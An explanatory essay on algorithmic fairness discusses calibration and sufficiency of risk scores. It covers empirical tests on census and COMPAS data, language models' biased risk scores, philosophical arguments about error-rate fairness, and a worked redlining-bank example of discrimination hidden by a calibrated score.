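Liu and colleagues tested the theory on two data sets. Adult, a standard benchmark drawn from census records, has 14 features for each of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The other has seven features for each of the 7,214 Broward County defendants from the COMPAS dispute. On each data set, they fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the records and tested it on the other 20%.

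On the Adult data, they first trained with every feature, including gender and race, and the 95% confidence intervals for the groups' outcome rates at each score overlapped. When they left out the group attribute, the score became slightly less calibrated, but the intervals still overlapped at every tenth of the scale. The intervals also overlapped at most or all points of the scale when they compared people by age, education, type of employer and weekly hours, or by race and gender combined. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of equality, though, because small groups have wide intervals that overlap easily.

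Nobody can measure excess risk on real data, since the Bayes score is unknown, so Liu and colleagues varied factors that should affect it. They trained on increasingly large samples of the Adult data and averaged the results over ten random draws. As the samples grew, both the loss and the sufficiency gap fell, and the sufficiency gap for race approached zero. The separation gap did not shrink and remained clearly above zero. When they removed features from the model, or restricted how much weight it could put on them, both the loss and the sufficiency gap rose.

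The Broward County results were noisier. With more training data, the sufficiency gap for race declined, while the separation gap levelled off at 0.05, about what the floor would suggest. The base rates there were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which gives a Q of nearly 0.06, and C should not be far below 1 because rearrest is hard to predict. For gender, the sufficiency gap began at about 0.03 and stayed there. A good part of that gap may be noise, because Liu and colleagues used eight bins for these estimates, which left about 180 test cases in each.

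### A by-product of training

Before this work, researchers had mostly treated calibration within groups as something a developer must enforce. In the 2019 conference version of their paper, Liu and colleagues instead describe it as a byproduct of unconstrained learning. They argue from this that sufficiency is an appropriate standard of fairness only for someone who already expects unconstrained learning to be fair when it has enough data.

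Suppose a critic worries that a bank's model, trained in the usual way on its past loans, treats some applicants unfairly, and the bank replies that the model's score satisfies sufficiency. This reply shows little more than that the bank trained its model competently, because ordinary training on plenty of data would probably produce a score that satisfies sufficiency anyway. Sufficiency also cannot answer a complaint that would apply even to the Bayes score, such as a complaint about unequal error rates.

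A failed sufficiency test is more informative than a passed one. If a score has a large sufficiency gap that isn't an artefact of binning or chance, its excess risk must also be substantial. The developer had too little data, used too rigid a model, or left out a relevant variable, as COMPAS did with gender. Any of these problems can be worth fixing for accuracy alone.

### Small groups and large networks

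The theorem applies to any score, including one from a neural network with billions of parameters. But the assumption that training lowers the excess risk for everybody may fail in a large network. A network with more parameters than examples can fit its training data almost perfectly, memorising some cases, and a low loss on those cases is then little evidence of how well it will predict new ones. Small groups are the most vulnerable to this problem. *On Learning Fairness and Accuracy on Multiple Subgroups* (Shui, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and proposes a training method to address it.

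The sufficiency gap is at most four times the average absolute distance between people's scores and the Bayes scores for their group. A single shared model will therefore have a small gap if it is close to the best model for each group. But fitting a separate model to a group with few members risks memorising the training data.

Shui and colleagues' method alternates between two steps. The first step trains a separate copy of the shared model on each group's data, with a penalty for straying from the shared model. The penalty lets a small group's copy use patterns that the other groups share. The second step moves the shared model towards the copies, giving each group equal weight whatever its size. On two text datasets, they report that the method gave a consistently smaller gap than rival methods, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method depends on the groups being reasonably alike.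 If the same features indicate very different risks in different groups, a shared score will predict badly and have a large gap.

Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting*, adjust the data instead of the model. They use a penalty, borrowed from image recognition research, that is low when the same final prediction rule is best in every group. Adding the penalty directly to training tends to fail in large networks, because it can fall to zero on the training data while the network still relies on the same information. They give the example of a common image network with 11.4 million parameters and only 200,000 pictures to train it on. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the network in an inner loop, measure the penalty in an outer loop, and use it to decide which training examples to keep. They report a better balance of accuracy and fairness on four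 data sets.

Zhao and colleagues define the "sufficiency gap" differently from Liu and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues' measure applies to a yes-or-no prediction for two groups, and it averages the difference in PPV and the difference in the share of unflagged people without the outcome. In the earlier court example, the PPV was 80% in both groups and the false omission rates were 10% and 40%, so 90% and 60% of unflagged people did not have the outcome. The measure is therefore (0 + 0.30)/2 = 0.15. Liu and colleagues' measure gives 0.075, because each group's false omission rate is 0.15 from the rate for all unflagged people, and only half of the people are unflagged. Figures from the two papers are not comparable.

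Hansen and colleagues ran the broadest test of how often developers need a special correction for groups. They used five data sets of tables, two of text and two of images, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group. For simple neural networks on tables, ordinary training did about as well as training followed by the correction. The correction could help with large image and language models, but older methods that recalibrate the score for everyone at once sometimes did nearly as well.

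This fits the theory, since ordinary training comes closest to the Bayes score on tables with a moderate number of informative columns. The corrections also have drawbacks. They need data that could have gone into training, and Hansen and colleagues found them very sensitive to their settings. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the way such methods repeatedly sort scores into bins. Meta nevertheless uses the method from *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) to calibrate scores in many subgroups in hundreds of its production models.

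### Language models as scorers

A general-purpose language model also produces a risk score when someone asks it how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. But its developer never trained it to minimise the loss on that population of applicants, so there is no reason to expect its excess risk to be low.

For *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) turned the American census records of 160,000 people into short descriptions covering ten features, and asked 17 language models whether each person earned more than $50,000. (Hardt also co-authored the theorem.) In one version, the model chose between two lettered answers, and its score was the probability it gave to the letter for the higher income. In the other, it stated a probability as a number. For comparison, they trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees,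 on 1.5 million other records.

The table shows the calibration error, which is the calibration gap with the whole population treated as one group, estimated using ten bins. The last column shows the chance that a randomly chosen high earner scores above a randomly chosen low earner when the models give lettered answers. All four language models were tuned to follow instructions.

| | Error, lettered answers | Error, stated number | Ranking |
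|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.00 | – | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | – | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Yi 34B | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, without seeing any labelled records from the task, but their scores were far from the actual rates. With lettered answer choices, instruction-tuned models gave scores near 0 or 1 even when the features left a person's income quite uncertain, while the untuned versions' scores clustered around 0.5.

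Cruz and colleagues then compared the three largest racial groups in the data. The two worst models, the instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, scored black people lower than Asian people with the same true rate of high income, by an average of 0.17 and 0.13 respectively. So among people with the same score, a larger share of the black people had a high income, which is a failure of sufficiency. If a lender applied one threshold to these scores, black applicants would need better prospects than Asian applicants to pass it. (The 0.17 and 0.13 are differences in score at the same outcome rate, so they are on a different scale from a sufficiency gap, which is a difference in outcome rate at the same score.) The other models showed no such striking differences, and some untuned ones erred in favour of black people.

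Later work found similar problems with overall calibration. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) covers 31 data sets and reports a median calibration error of 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for a small Llama model, though the rankings were again useful. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) suggests that the population in the task may differ from the one reflected in the model's training text. All these models are much less capable than those of late 2026, and the 2024 results varied so much between models that they are a poor guide to how a current model would score different groups.

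Relabelling the scores using some records with known outcomes would fix the overall error but not the difference between black and Asian people. Detecting that difference requires records that include group membership. Cruz and colleagues advise against using such scores for consequential decisions without a full fairness audit.

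## The view that fair scores must be sufficient

Defenders of sufficiency usually start from how people use scores. A judge who sees a 7 takes it as evidence of the defendant's risk of reoffending. Suppose 60% of men who score 7 reoffend but only 45% of women do, which is roughly the COMPAS pattern in Broward County. A 7 then indicates a higher risk for men than for women, and a judge who applies one threshold to everyone will treat equally risky men and women differently.

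Defenders of sufficiency usually say that a score should mean the same thing in every group, though Hu objects that no imperfect score can do so for all the groups a person belongs to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the demand as one version of the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. It adds that the maxim alone cannot settle the COMPAS dispute, because the tool's critics can also appeal to the maxim if they compare people with the same outcome instead of the same score. The defenders' best reply is that a judge has to decide before knowing the outcome.

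Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, add the practical worry that if a score meant different things for black and white defendants, judges would have an incentive to consider race when interpreting it. A judge who knew that the score overstated the risk of black defendants would make better decisions by lowering it for them. People who cannot rely on a score's probabilities also have reason to mistrust it and may misuse it. Calibration within groups removes the incentive to consider race when interpreting the score, but as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge, a biased judge can still treat the same estimate differently for defendants of different groups.

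Long applies the argument to thresholds. Suppose that a score of 8 corresponds to an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for black defendants, and that judges who don't know this detain everyone who scores 8 or more. A black defendant who scores 8 then has a 40% chance of not being rearrested if released, compared with 20% for a white defendant. The result is the same as if the judges had calibrated scores and openly detained black defendants at 6 or above and white defendants at 8 or above. If detention is equally bad for both groups, the open policy is plainly unfair, so Long concludes that the judges' unknowing use of unequal thresholds is unfair too. The argument doesn't depend on base rates, because a score can overstate the risk of any group.

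The argument assumes that the right threshold is the same for both groups. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention does more harm to black defendants and their communities, which might justify a higher threshold for detaining them. A miscalibrated score could produce the same decisions as that policy, but only by coincidence. Once a court has set the right thresholds, miscalibration generally makes its decisions deviate from them.

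### Why a single threshold maximises expected benefit

Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the best threshold from the value of each possible result. In the case of bail, there are four.

| | Would not reoffend | Would reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Release | benefit b₀₀ | cost c₀₁ |
| Detain | cost c₁₀ | benefit b₁₁ |

If a defendant's true risk is r, the expected values of the two decisions are

release: b₀₀(1 − r) − c₀₁r

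detain: b₁₁r − c₁₀(1 − r)

The first falls as r rises and the second grows, so they cross once. Detention is the better choice when

r ≥ (b₀₀ + c₁₀) / (b₀₀ + b₁₁ + c₀₁ + c₁₀)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If the four values are the same for everyone, the threshold is too, and using it for everyone gives the best expected result in each case and therefore in total. The defendant's group does not appear in the formula. Long gives an equivalent formula and points out that the four values can differ between groups as long as the ratio that sets the threshold is the same.

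For bail, Corbett-Davies and Goel simplify the formula to the cost of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold is 50%. If we set the cost of detention at 1, detaining someone with risk r has an expected value of 2r − 1. Suppose a court detained members of one group at a risk of 40% or more and members of another at 60% or more. It would lose 0.1 on each person in the first group it detained at 45% risk, and forgo 0.1 on each person in the second group it released at 55%.

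Intentionally or not, such a court holds one group to a different standard and so serves its own stated aim less well. The economist Gary Becker called this taste-based discrimination. A single threshold on true risk rules it out and may also be best for each community considered separately. People who commit violent crimes usually know their victims, so much of the benefit of detaining a dangerous defendant goes to the defendant's own community.

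Calibration matters because true risk is unknown in practice. If a score is calibrated within groups, a judge who knows only a defendant's score and group can compare the score directly with the threshold and ignore the group. If the score is only sufficient, the judge must first convert it to the risk it corresponds to, but can then use the same rule for every group.

Without sufficiency, there may be no good common rule. Suppose the threshold in the opening example is 50%. Detaining a man who scores 7 has an expected value of 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, while detaining a woman who scores 7 has an expected value of 2 × 0.45 − 1 = −0.1. Treating everyone with a 7 the same way is therefore a mistake for one group or the other. The judge does best by taking gender into account, and Pleiss and colleagues describe the same incentive in the case of race.

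Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves give calibration a smaller role. They want scores as close as possible to true risk. Such scores typically satisfy sufficiency, but Corbett-Davies and Goel call this "largely incidental" to the appeal of a single threshold. Their derivation is therefore an argument for accuracy first, and for sufficiency only as a property of accurate scores.

They also list limits to the derivation. The costs may differ between people. The decision-maker may prefer a guaranteed result to a gamble with a better average. A bank may have more good applicants than money to lend. One decision can change the value of another, as when a university admits students partly because a diverse class benefits everyone in it.

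### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests eleven statistical criteria that writers have proposed as necessary for fairness. He describes an obviously fair predictor and rules out every criterion it violates, since a fair predictor must meet every requirement of fairness. He uses "unfairness" to mean unfairness to individuals because of their group, and he judges the predictions, not the decisions that people base on them.

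In his case, everyone receives a coin at random. The coins are biased to different degrees, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, the predictor uses the chance on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

It is hard to see how this predictor could wrong anyone because of their room. It uses only the label, which is clearly the relevant fact, and the label is not a proxy for the room because chance determined both. No other predictor could be expected to do as well.

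Hedden puts 20 people in each room. In room A, 12 have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, he assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. That gives 9 + 1 = 10 heads in room A and 6 + 4 = 10 in room B, so both rooms have a base rate of 50%. The predictor nevertheless violates ten of the eleven criteria, each of which requires some quantity to be equal across the rooms.

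| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
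| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Number predicted to get heads divided by number who do | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The differences arise because the coins in room A are further from 0.5, which makes them easier to predict. The impossibility theorems had led many people to blame unequal base rates for such conflicts. Here the base rates are equal, but a fair predictor still has unequal error rates.

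The eleventh criterion, calibration within groups, survives however the coins are distributed, because a coin labelled 0.6 has a 60% chance of landing heads in either room. Actual tosses could depart from that rate by luck, so Hedden defines all the criteria in terms of expected rates. (No label appears in both rooms in his example, so sufficiency holds trivially there, but it would also hold if some of the 0.6 coins moved to room A.)

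For a yes-or-no prediction, sufficiency requires equal positive predictive values (predictive parity) and equal false omission rates across groups. Hedden's case violates both conditions, with positive predictive values of 75% and 60% and false omission rates of 12.5% and 40%. His argument therefore rules out sufficiency as a requirement on yes-or-no predictions, but not as a requirement on scores. The requirements it rules out include predictive parity, which Northpointe cited in defence of COMPAS.

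Although a single case can show that a criterion is unnecessary for fairness, Hedden recognises that it can't show that one is necessary, since a fair predictor may have properties that fairness doesn't demand. He therefore gives a separate argument for calibration, which is essentially the argument from evidence. If the same score meant different probabilities in two groups, he writes, this would seem to amount to "treating individuals differently in virtue of their differing group membership". He adds in a footnote that fairness may require only sufficiency, which is equal outcome rates across groups at each score. The further demand that the rate equal the score would then be a matter of accuracy.

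He concludes that none of the eleven criteria is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration within groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves out the "perhaps" and describes him as treating calibration within groups as necessary. He also says calibration is probably not enough for fairness, which may require, for instance, that a predictor ignore group membership.

The requirement to ignore group membership can conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. Only a predictor that takes the room into account can be calibrated within groups. Hedden leaves open whether this is a true dilemma, but if one requirement must be dropped, he is inclined to drop the one about ignoring the group.

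Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's label describes that coin alone and could be worked out by tossing it many times. A COMPAS score has to rely on what other defendants did, because a court can't repeatedly release the same defendant to see what happens. They argue that judging people by the conduct of others is wrong unless something justifies it, and that the justification might require the harm from mistakes to be shared proportionately between groups. Equal error rates could then be necessary for a tool like COMPAS even though they are unnecessary for coins. They claim only that the coin case doesn't rule this out.

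A second version of the case partly answers these objections. Hedden takes any perfectly calibrated score for a real outcome, such as reoffending, and imagines assigning the people scored to two rooms at random. Error rates could again differ between the rooms without the score being unfair to anyone because of their room. This version covers scores built from other people's records, but it still uses rooms, and Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and influences how people behave. He replies that he needs only one fair case that violates a criterion to show that the criterion is not necessary for fairness. That is correct for a claim about all possible predictors, but it does not rule out a criterion that matters only for groups with such a history.

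### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness at all, which is a stronger claim than that they are unnecessary for fairness. In his main example, a teacher grades two sections of 30 students each, and every paper deserves either an A or a B. In Section 1, 10 papers deserve a B, and in Section 2, 20 do. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are deserved. The undeserved Bs go to 2 of the 20 students who deserved an A in Section 1 (10%) and 4 of the 10 who deserved an A in Section 2 (40%).

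Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the grading procedure was the same there. If a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can complain that it is unfair. Defendants whose risk is overstated because of their group do have such a reason. So would students in Section 1 if the teacher graded them more harshly and gave out 12 Bs, 3 of them undeserved. The false positive rate in Section 1 would still be only 15%, but Filbert should then prefer to stay in Section 2.

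Filbert's case depends on whether his own paper would have received the same grade in either section, and we can't tell that from the numbers alone. If the teacher randomly misgraded papers that deserved an A, and did so four times as often in Section 2, Filbert would be right to want to move. Long's answer works if the teacher applied one standard throughout and the A papers in Section 2 were harder to tell from B papers. The example also meets only half of sufficiency, since 2 of the 20 As in Section 1 are undeserved, compared with 4 of the 10 in Section 2. But the argument does not depend on this flaw, because a flag can meet both halves and still have very different false positive rates.

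His second argument starts from the fact that, with a calibrated score, equalising false positive rates means setting a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate, whatever the decision is about. For detention, that would mean detaining fewer black defendants, which many people would welcome. But suppose a city gave cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require black residents to be at higher risk than white residents to get the money. If unequal rates were unfair in themselves, there would always be some reason to make such changes, and Long thinks there is no reason to make this one.

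Long suggests that equal rates seem fair because people are thinking of a different situation. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are all known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 of them have to stay behind. A fair lottery would give each person the same one-in-five chance of exclusion. The organisers can equalise those chances because they know who is short enough, but a judge does not know which defendants would stay out of trouble and can only weigh the risk in each case.

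He accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Many needless detentions in one community may do more damage than the same number spread more widely. Each mistake there would then be more harmful, and that harm, rather than the inequality of the rates, would justify a higher threshold.

### When people's interests make calibration a requirement

Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires sufficiency depends on how people use the score and what they stand to lose. They call sufficiency "between-group calibration" and consider a score unfair when its use is discriminatory. Following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, they define discrimination roughly as treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, when the treatment either would leave the group worse off if it happened often or comes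 from hostility or a belief that the group is inferior.

In the first case, Ann and Bob use a website that tells them how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film is worth +1 if they enjoy it and −1 if they don't, and not watching is worth 0. A film that they have a chance p of enjoying is therefore worth 2p − 1 on average, so they should watch it if p is above 0.5. The scores for Ann and other women are the true chances. If Ann's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule gives her an average gain of 0.25 per recommendation, the most any rule could.

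The scores for men are wrong, but Bob trusts them. If each were 0.2 too high, for instance, he would watch every film he had more than a 30% chance of enjoying, and his average gain would fall to 0.21. So men who use the site are worse off than women because of how it treats men, which meets the definition of discrimination.

Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Suppose men and women watch equally many films that they should have skipped, but the men had about a 10% chance of enjoying theirs and the women about a 40% chance. Each mistake then leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by only 0.2. Bob escapes harm if all his scores fall on the correct side of 0.5, even if they are inaccurate. But this is unlikely to protect every man, because people with different alternatives need different thresholds. Someone who would otherwise read a book worth 0.5 should watch only films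 they have more than a 75% chance of enjoying.

In the second case, a judge decides whether to release prisoners on parole. Loi and Heitz assume that a prisoner suffers one unit of harm if kept in prison when they would not have reoffended, and no harm otherwise. For each sex, the average harm to prisoners who would not reoffend is then the false positive rate. If the judge uses different thresholds for men and women to equalise the error rates, neither sex is worse off by this measure. The resulting flag fails sufficiency when base rates differ, but Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge does not discriminate by using it. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen himself denies that a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring.

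The parole result depends heavily on how one counts the harm. Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women would reoffend, and the false positive rate is 20% for both. The judge then needlessly keeps 8 of every 100 men and 12 of every 100 women in prison. The harm is greater for women when averaged over all prisoners instead of only those who would not reoffend. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that other ways of modelling harm could lead to different fairness requirements.

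The case also concerns a flag, not necessarily the score behind it. In one version, the score is calibrated within groups, and the flag violates sufficiency only because the court applies different thresholds to men and women. Someone who agrees with Long that scores should be calibrated and that unequal harms can justify unequal thresholds could accept this version. In the other version, the court applies one threshold to a miscalibrated score chosen to make the error rates match. Both versions could produce the same decisions, but in the second the judge would see a score that overstated or understated the risk for one sex.

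Loi and Heitz suggest that calibration is most likely to be a moral requirement where people receive a score directly and use it to make their own choices, as Ann and Bob do. When somebody else makes the decision, whether a failure of sufficiency is unfair depends on who is harmed by the mistakes and how badly.

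## The view that a sufficient score can hide discrimination

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that someone who wants to discriminate can do so with a score that satisfies sufficiency. They agree that a score should correspond to the same risk in every group, but they object to treating sufficiency as evidence that a tool is unbiased, as both Northpointe and Flores et al. did in the COMPAS dispute. Most arguments for sufficiency make only the weaker claim that a fair score must have it.

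The main example for this view is a bank that wants to turn away black applicants without using race. It scores people only by where they live and ignores everything else it knows about them. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods, named after American maps of the 1930s that marked supposedly risky areas in red. The bank can do this with a sufficient score if black and white applicants from the same area default at similar rates and most black applicants live in areas where defaults are common.

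### A bank that scores by neighbourhood

Suppose a city has two areas. In the North, half of the applicants have a 5% risk of default and half have a 15% risk. In the South, half have a 5% risk and half have a 35% risk. Within each area, the split is the same for both races, but 80% of white applicants live in the North and 80% of black applicants live in the South. The bank has every applicant's income on file, which is enough to tell the safer half of each area from the riskier half. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 15%.

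If the bank uses income, each applicant's score is their true risk, and the bank refuses only the riskier half of the South, which is 40% of black applicants and 10% of white applicants. If the bank scores by area alone, everyone gets their area's average risk as a score, 10% in the North and 20% in the South. The bank then refuses the whole South, which is 80% of black applicants and 20% of white applicants.

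Both scores have a sufficiency gap of zero. For instance, among people with an area score of 20%, 20% of black applicants and 20% of white applicants default. The table compares the two methods, treating a refusal as the flag. Each cell gives the figure for black applicants, then the figure for white applicants.

| | Area only | Area and income |
|---|---|---|
| Share refused | 80% / 20% | 40% / 10% |
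| Default rate among those refused | 20% / 20% | 35% / 35% |
| Default rate among those accepted | 10% / 10% | 6.7% / 9.4% |
| False positive rate | 78% / 18% | 32% / 7% |

The redlining bank's decisions satisfy sufficiency too, since black and white applicants default at the same rate both among those refused and among those accepted. The honest bank's decisions don't, because most of the black applicants it accepts have a 5% risk, whereas nearly half of the white applicants it accepts are northerners with a 15% risk. An auditor who applied the criterion to decisions would therefore pass the redlining bank and fail the honest one.

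Comparing error rates, as ProPublica did, would not distinguish the two banks either. At both banks, Black applicants who would have repaid are about 4.3 times as likely to be refused as white applicants who would have.

The injustice is easier to see in individual cases. Out of 100 black and 100 white applicants, the redlining bank refuses 40 black applicants with a 5% risk of default and lends to 40 white applicants with a 15% risk. It applies the same threshold to everyone's score, but no applicant from the south can score below it, however low their own risk is.

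The example depends on the two races having the same mix of risks within each area. If 70% of white southerners were in the safer category instead of half, 14% of them would default, compared with 20% of black southerners, and the area score would fail the sufficiency test. A bank that discriminates in this way therefore needs a variable that is correlated with race but leaves little difference in default rates between black and white people who share the same value of it.

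### Merging low and high risks

Redlining is one case of a general method. Start with scores that equal people's true risks, and pick n₁ people with risk r₁ and n₂ people with risk r₂, all from the same group. Then give them all the average:

r̄ = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

This average is also the rate at which the outcome occurs among them, so the new score is still calibrated. If members of another group already had a score of r̄, the outcome occurs among them at that rate too, so sufficiency still holds. Someone could repeat the step until everyone in the group had a score equal to the group's base rate.

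Merging can, however, move people across a threshold. Low-risk people end up above the threshold if the average is above it, as happened to the safer half of the South, and high-risk people end up below it if the average is below.

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a court could use the method in this second way to protect white defendants. Suppose the court detains anyone with a risk of 50% or more, and that 80 white defendants have a risk of 10% and 20 have a risk of 60%. If the court merges the two groups and gives everyone in them the average score of 20%, it releases all of them. If it leaves the scores of black defendants unchanged, it detains every black defendant with a risk of 60%, even though the scores are calibrated for both races.

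The gender-blind COMPAS scores are a milder case of such merging, and a comparison by race alone doesn't reveal it.

Labels such as "low" and "high" can also hide discrimination, because whoever defines them can use different cut-offs for different groups. The table gives an invented example with 300 defendants in group A and 400 in group B.

| True risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100, labelled high | none |
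| 60% | none | 100, labelled high |
| 40% | 100, labelled high | 100, labelled low |
| 20% | 100, labelled low | none |
| 10% | none | 200, labelled low |

In both groups, 60% of the defendants labelled high and 20% of those labelled low reoffend, so the label satisfies sufficiency exactly. But a court that detains everyone labelled high will detain the group A defendants with a 40% risk and release the group B defendants with the same risk. A comparison of reoffending rates within each category, like the one Flores and colleagues made for COMPAS, could not detect this unequal treatment.

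### What the bank gives up

A threshold of 15% makes sense for a bank that earns $1,500 when a borrower repays and loses $8,500 when a borrower defaults. Its expected profit on a loan with risk r is

1,500(1 − r) − 8,500r = 1,500 − 10,000r

A lender expects to make $1,000 on a loan at a risk of 5%, nothing at 15%, and to lose $2,000 at 35%. With 100 black and 100 white applicants, each area has 50 people with a 5% risk. A bank that uses income lends to all 100 of them and expects to make $100,000. Loans to the northerners with a 15% risk add nothing. The redlining bank lends only in the North and expects to make $50,000. It gives up half the profit it could expect in order to avoid the South, where it refuses 50 applicants with a 5% risk, 40 of them black.

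Gary Becker based his 1957 theory of taste-based discrimination on sacrifices of this kind. Chicago Booth's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* illustrates his central observation with an employer who doesn't want to hire black workers. If discrimination has pushed black workers' wages below those of equally qualified white workers, the employer has to pay more for white staff, so discriminating costs the employer as well as the victim. The encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic* adds that Becker measured the strength of a prejudice by how much money or other resources a person would give up to avoid a group. By that measure, the bank's prejudice costs it $1,000 for each good customer it turns away.

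Economists distinguish this taste-based discrimination from statistical discrimination, in which someone uses group membership to make better predictions for a purpose unrelated to prejudice. For example, a car insurer might charge men more because they have more accidents.

If area were all the bank knew, it could reasonably say that it was only using area in the same way, because the average loan in the South loses $500 and refusing the whole area would be the most profitable policy. But the bank also has income on file. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the refused applicants creditworthy in the sense that the bank would have lent to them if it had used all its information.

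This leaves a loophole, since a bank could avoid asking about income. Becker's reasoning still applies if asking would pay for itself. In the example, knowing the incomes of the 100 southern applicants is worth $50,000, so a bank that didn't ask would be giving up money unless each inquiry cost more than $500. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that better data can be expensive, but note that a fairly short list of features usually provides most of the predictive power.

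### Malice and carelessness

In 2023, Corbett-Davies and Goel published a longer version of their paper with three co-authors in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It no longer lists calibration as a separate definition of fairness, because whether a score is calibrated depends closely on whether the model uses group membership. It still recommends that auditors check calibration, and keeps the example of the redlining bank to show why that check is not enough.

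The new version also adds a medical example. Doctors might screen patients for diabetes if their risk is at least 1.5%. Corbett-Davies and Goel used age, body mass index and race to estimate that 81% of Asian patients in an American health survey were above that threshold. They found that the share would rise to 97% if the data used to train the model contained errors in the Asian patients' age and body mass index.

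Because of the errors, patients with the same recorded age and weight differ more in their true risk, and the model gives them all the average for that record. The estimates therefore move towards the average for all Asian patients, 11%, which is far above the threshold. At least 16 in every 100 Asian patients would be sent for a blood test that accurate records would have shown to be unnecessary. The scores are still calibrated, and comparing them with accurate scores for white patients reveals nothing wrong.

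A malicious designer could add such errors on purpose, but Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the same pattern could come from "negligence rather than malice". Similarly, in the bank example, a manager who hates black people and one who neglected to add income to the model would refuse the same applicants and lose the same $50,000.

Economists differ on whether the careless manager is prejudiced in Becker's sense. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe taste-based discriminators as people who "act as if" they had a preference for bias, which seems to cover the careless manager too. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) reserve the term "taste-based discrimination" for actual preferences, such as animus towards a group, and classify discrimination based on mistaken beliefs separately. In their review of nearly three decades of economic research on discrimination,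 fewer than 7% of the papers accounted for mistaken beliefs in their analysis.

An experiment by Bohren and colleagues shows how easily mistaken beliefs about a group can be confused with dislike of it. Participants playing employers offered wages to workers who had answered a set of questions. They offered Americans less than Indians, although both groups had done equally well. When asked what they expected, the employers revealed that they wrongly believed the Americans had done much worse. Without that question, the lower offers would usually be read as a dislike of hiring Americans. After learning the true averages, the employers changed their offers in the direction the correction implied.

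The same approach could be tried on the bank by showing the managers that half of the South has a 5% risk. Managers who had merely been careless should then start lending there. Any who kept refusing the whole area would find it harder to blame ignorance. The 40 black applicants with a 5% risk are refused whatever the motive, but the motive affects what would end the refusals.

### Whether a check of accuracy would expose it

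Defenders of sufficiency can reasonably reply that the area score is unfair because it is inaccurate, and that nobody should expect a comparison between groups to measure accuracy. Hedden, for one, thought calibration was probably not enough for fairness. On this view, an auditor should test for sufficiency and also check that the score makes good use of the available information.

The area score would fail the second check by a wide margin. It differs from the true risk by 0.05 for everyone in the North and 0.15 for everyone in the South, so its excess risk under squared loss is (0.0025 + 0.0225)/2 = 0.0125. Yet its sufficiency gap is zero. This is consistent with the theorem by Liu and colleagues, which shows that a low excess risk implies a small sufficiency gap, but not the converse.

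An auditor can estimate only the loss itself, though, which is 0.125 for the area score. The best possible score has a loss of 0.1125, so the area score's loss is only 11% higher than the minimum, although it costs the bank half its profit. Without knowing the minimum, the auditor cannot tell whether 0.125 reflects a bad model or an outcome that is hard to predict.

More data of the same kind would not help. Suppose that in a second city everyone in the North really does have a 10% risk and everyone in the South a 20% risk, regardless of income or anything else. A bank there that scores by area is predicting as accurately as it can. An auditor who received only the race, score and outcome of every applicant would see the same pattern in both cities, with 20 defaults among every 100 southerners of either race. No calculation from those data could show whether a bank had left useful information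 out of its scores.

The auditor therefore needs the income data that the bank left out. With it, the auditor can see that, among applicants who score 20%, those in the safer income bracket default 5% of the time and the others 35% of the time.

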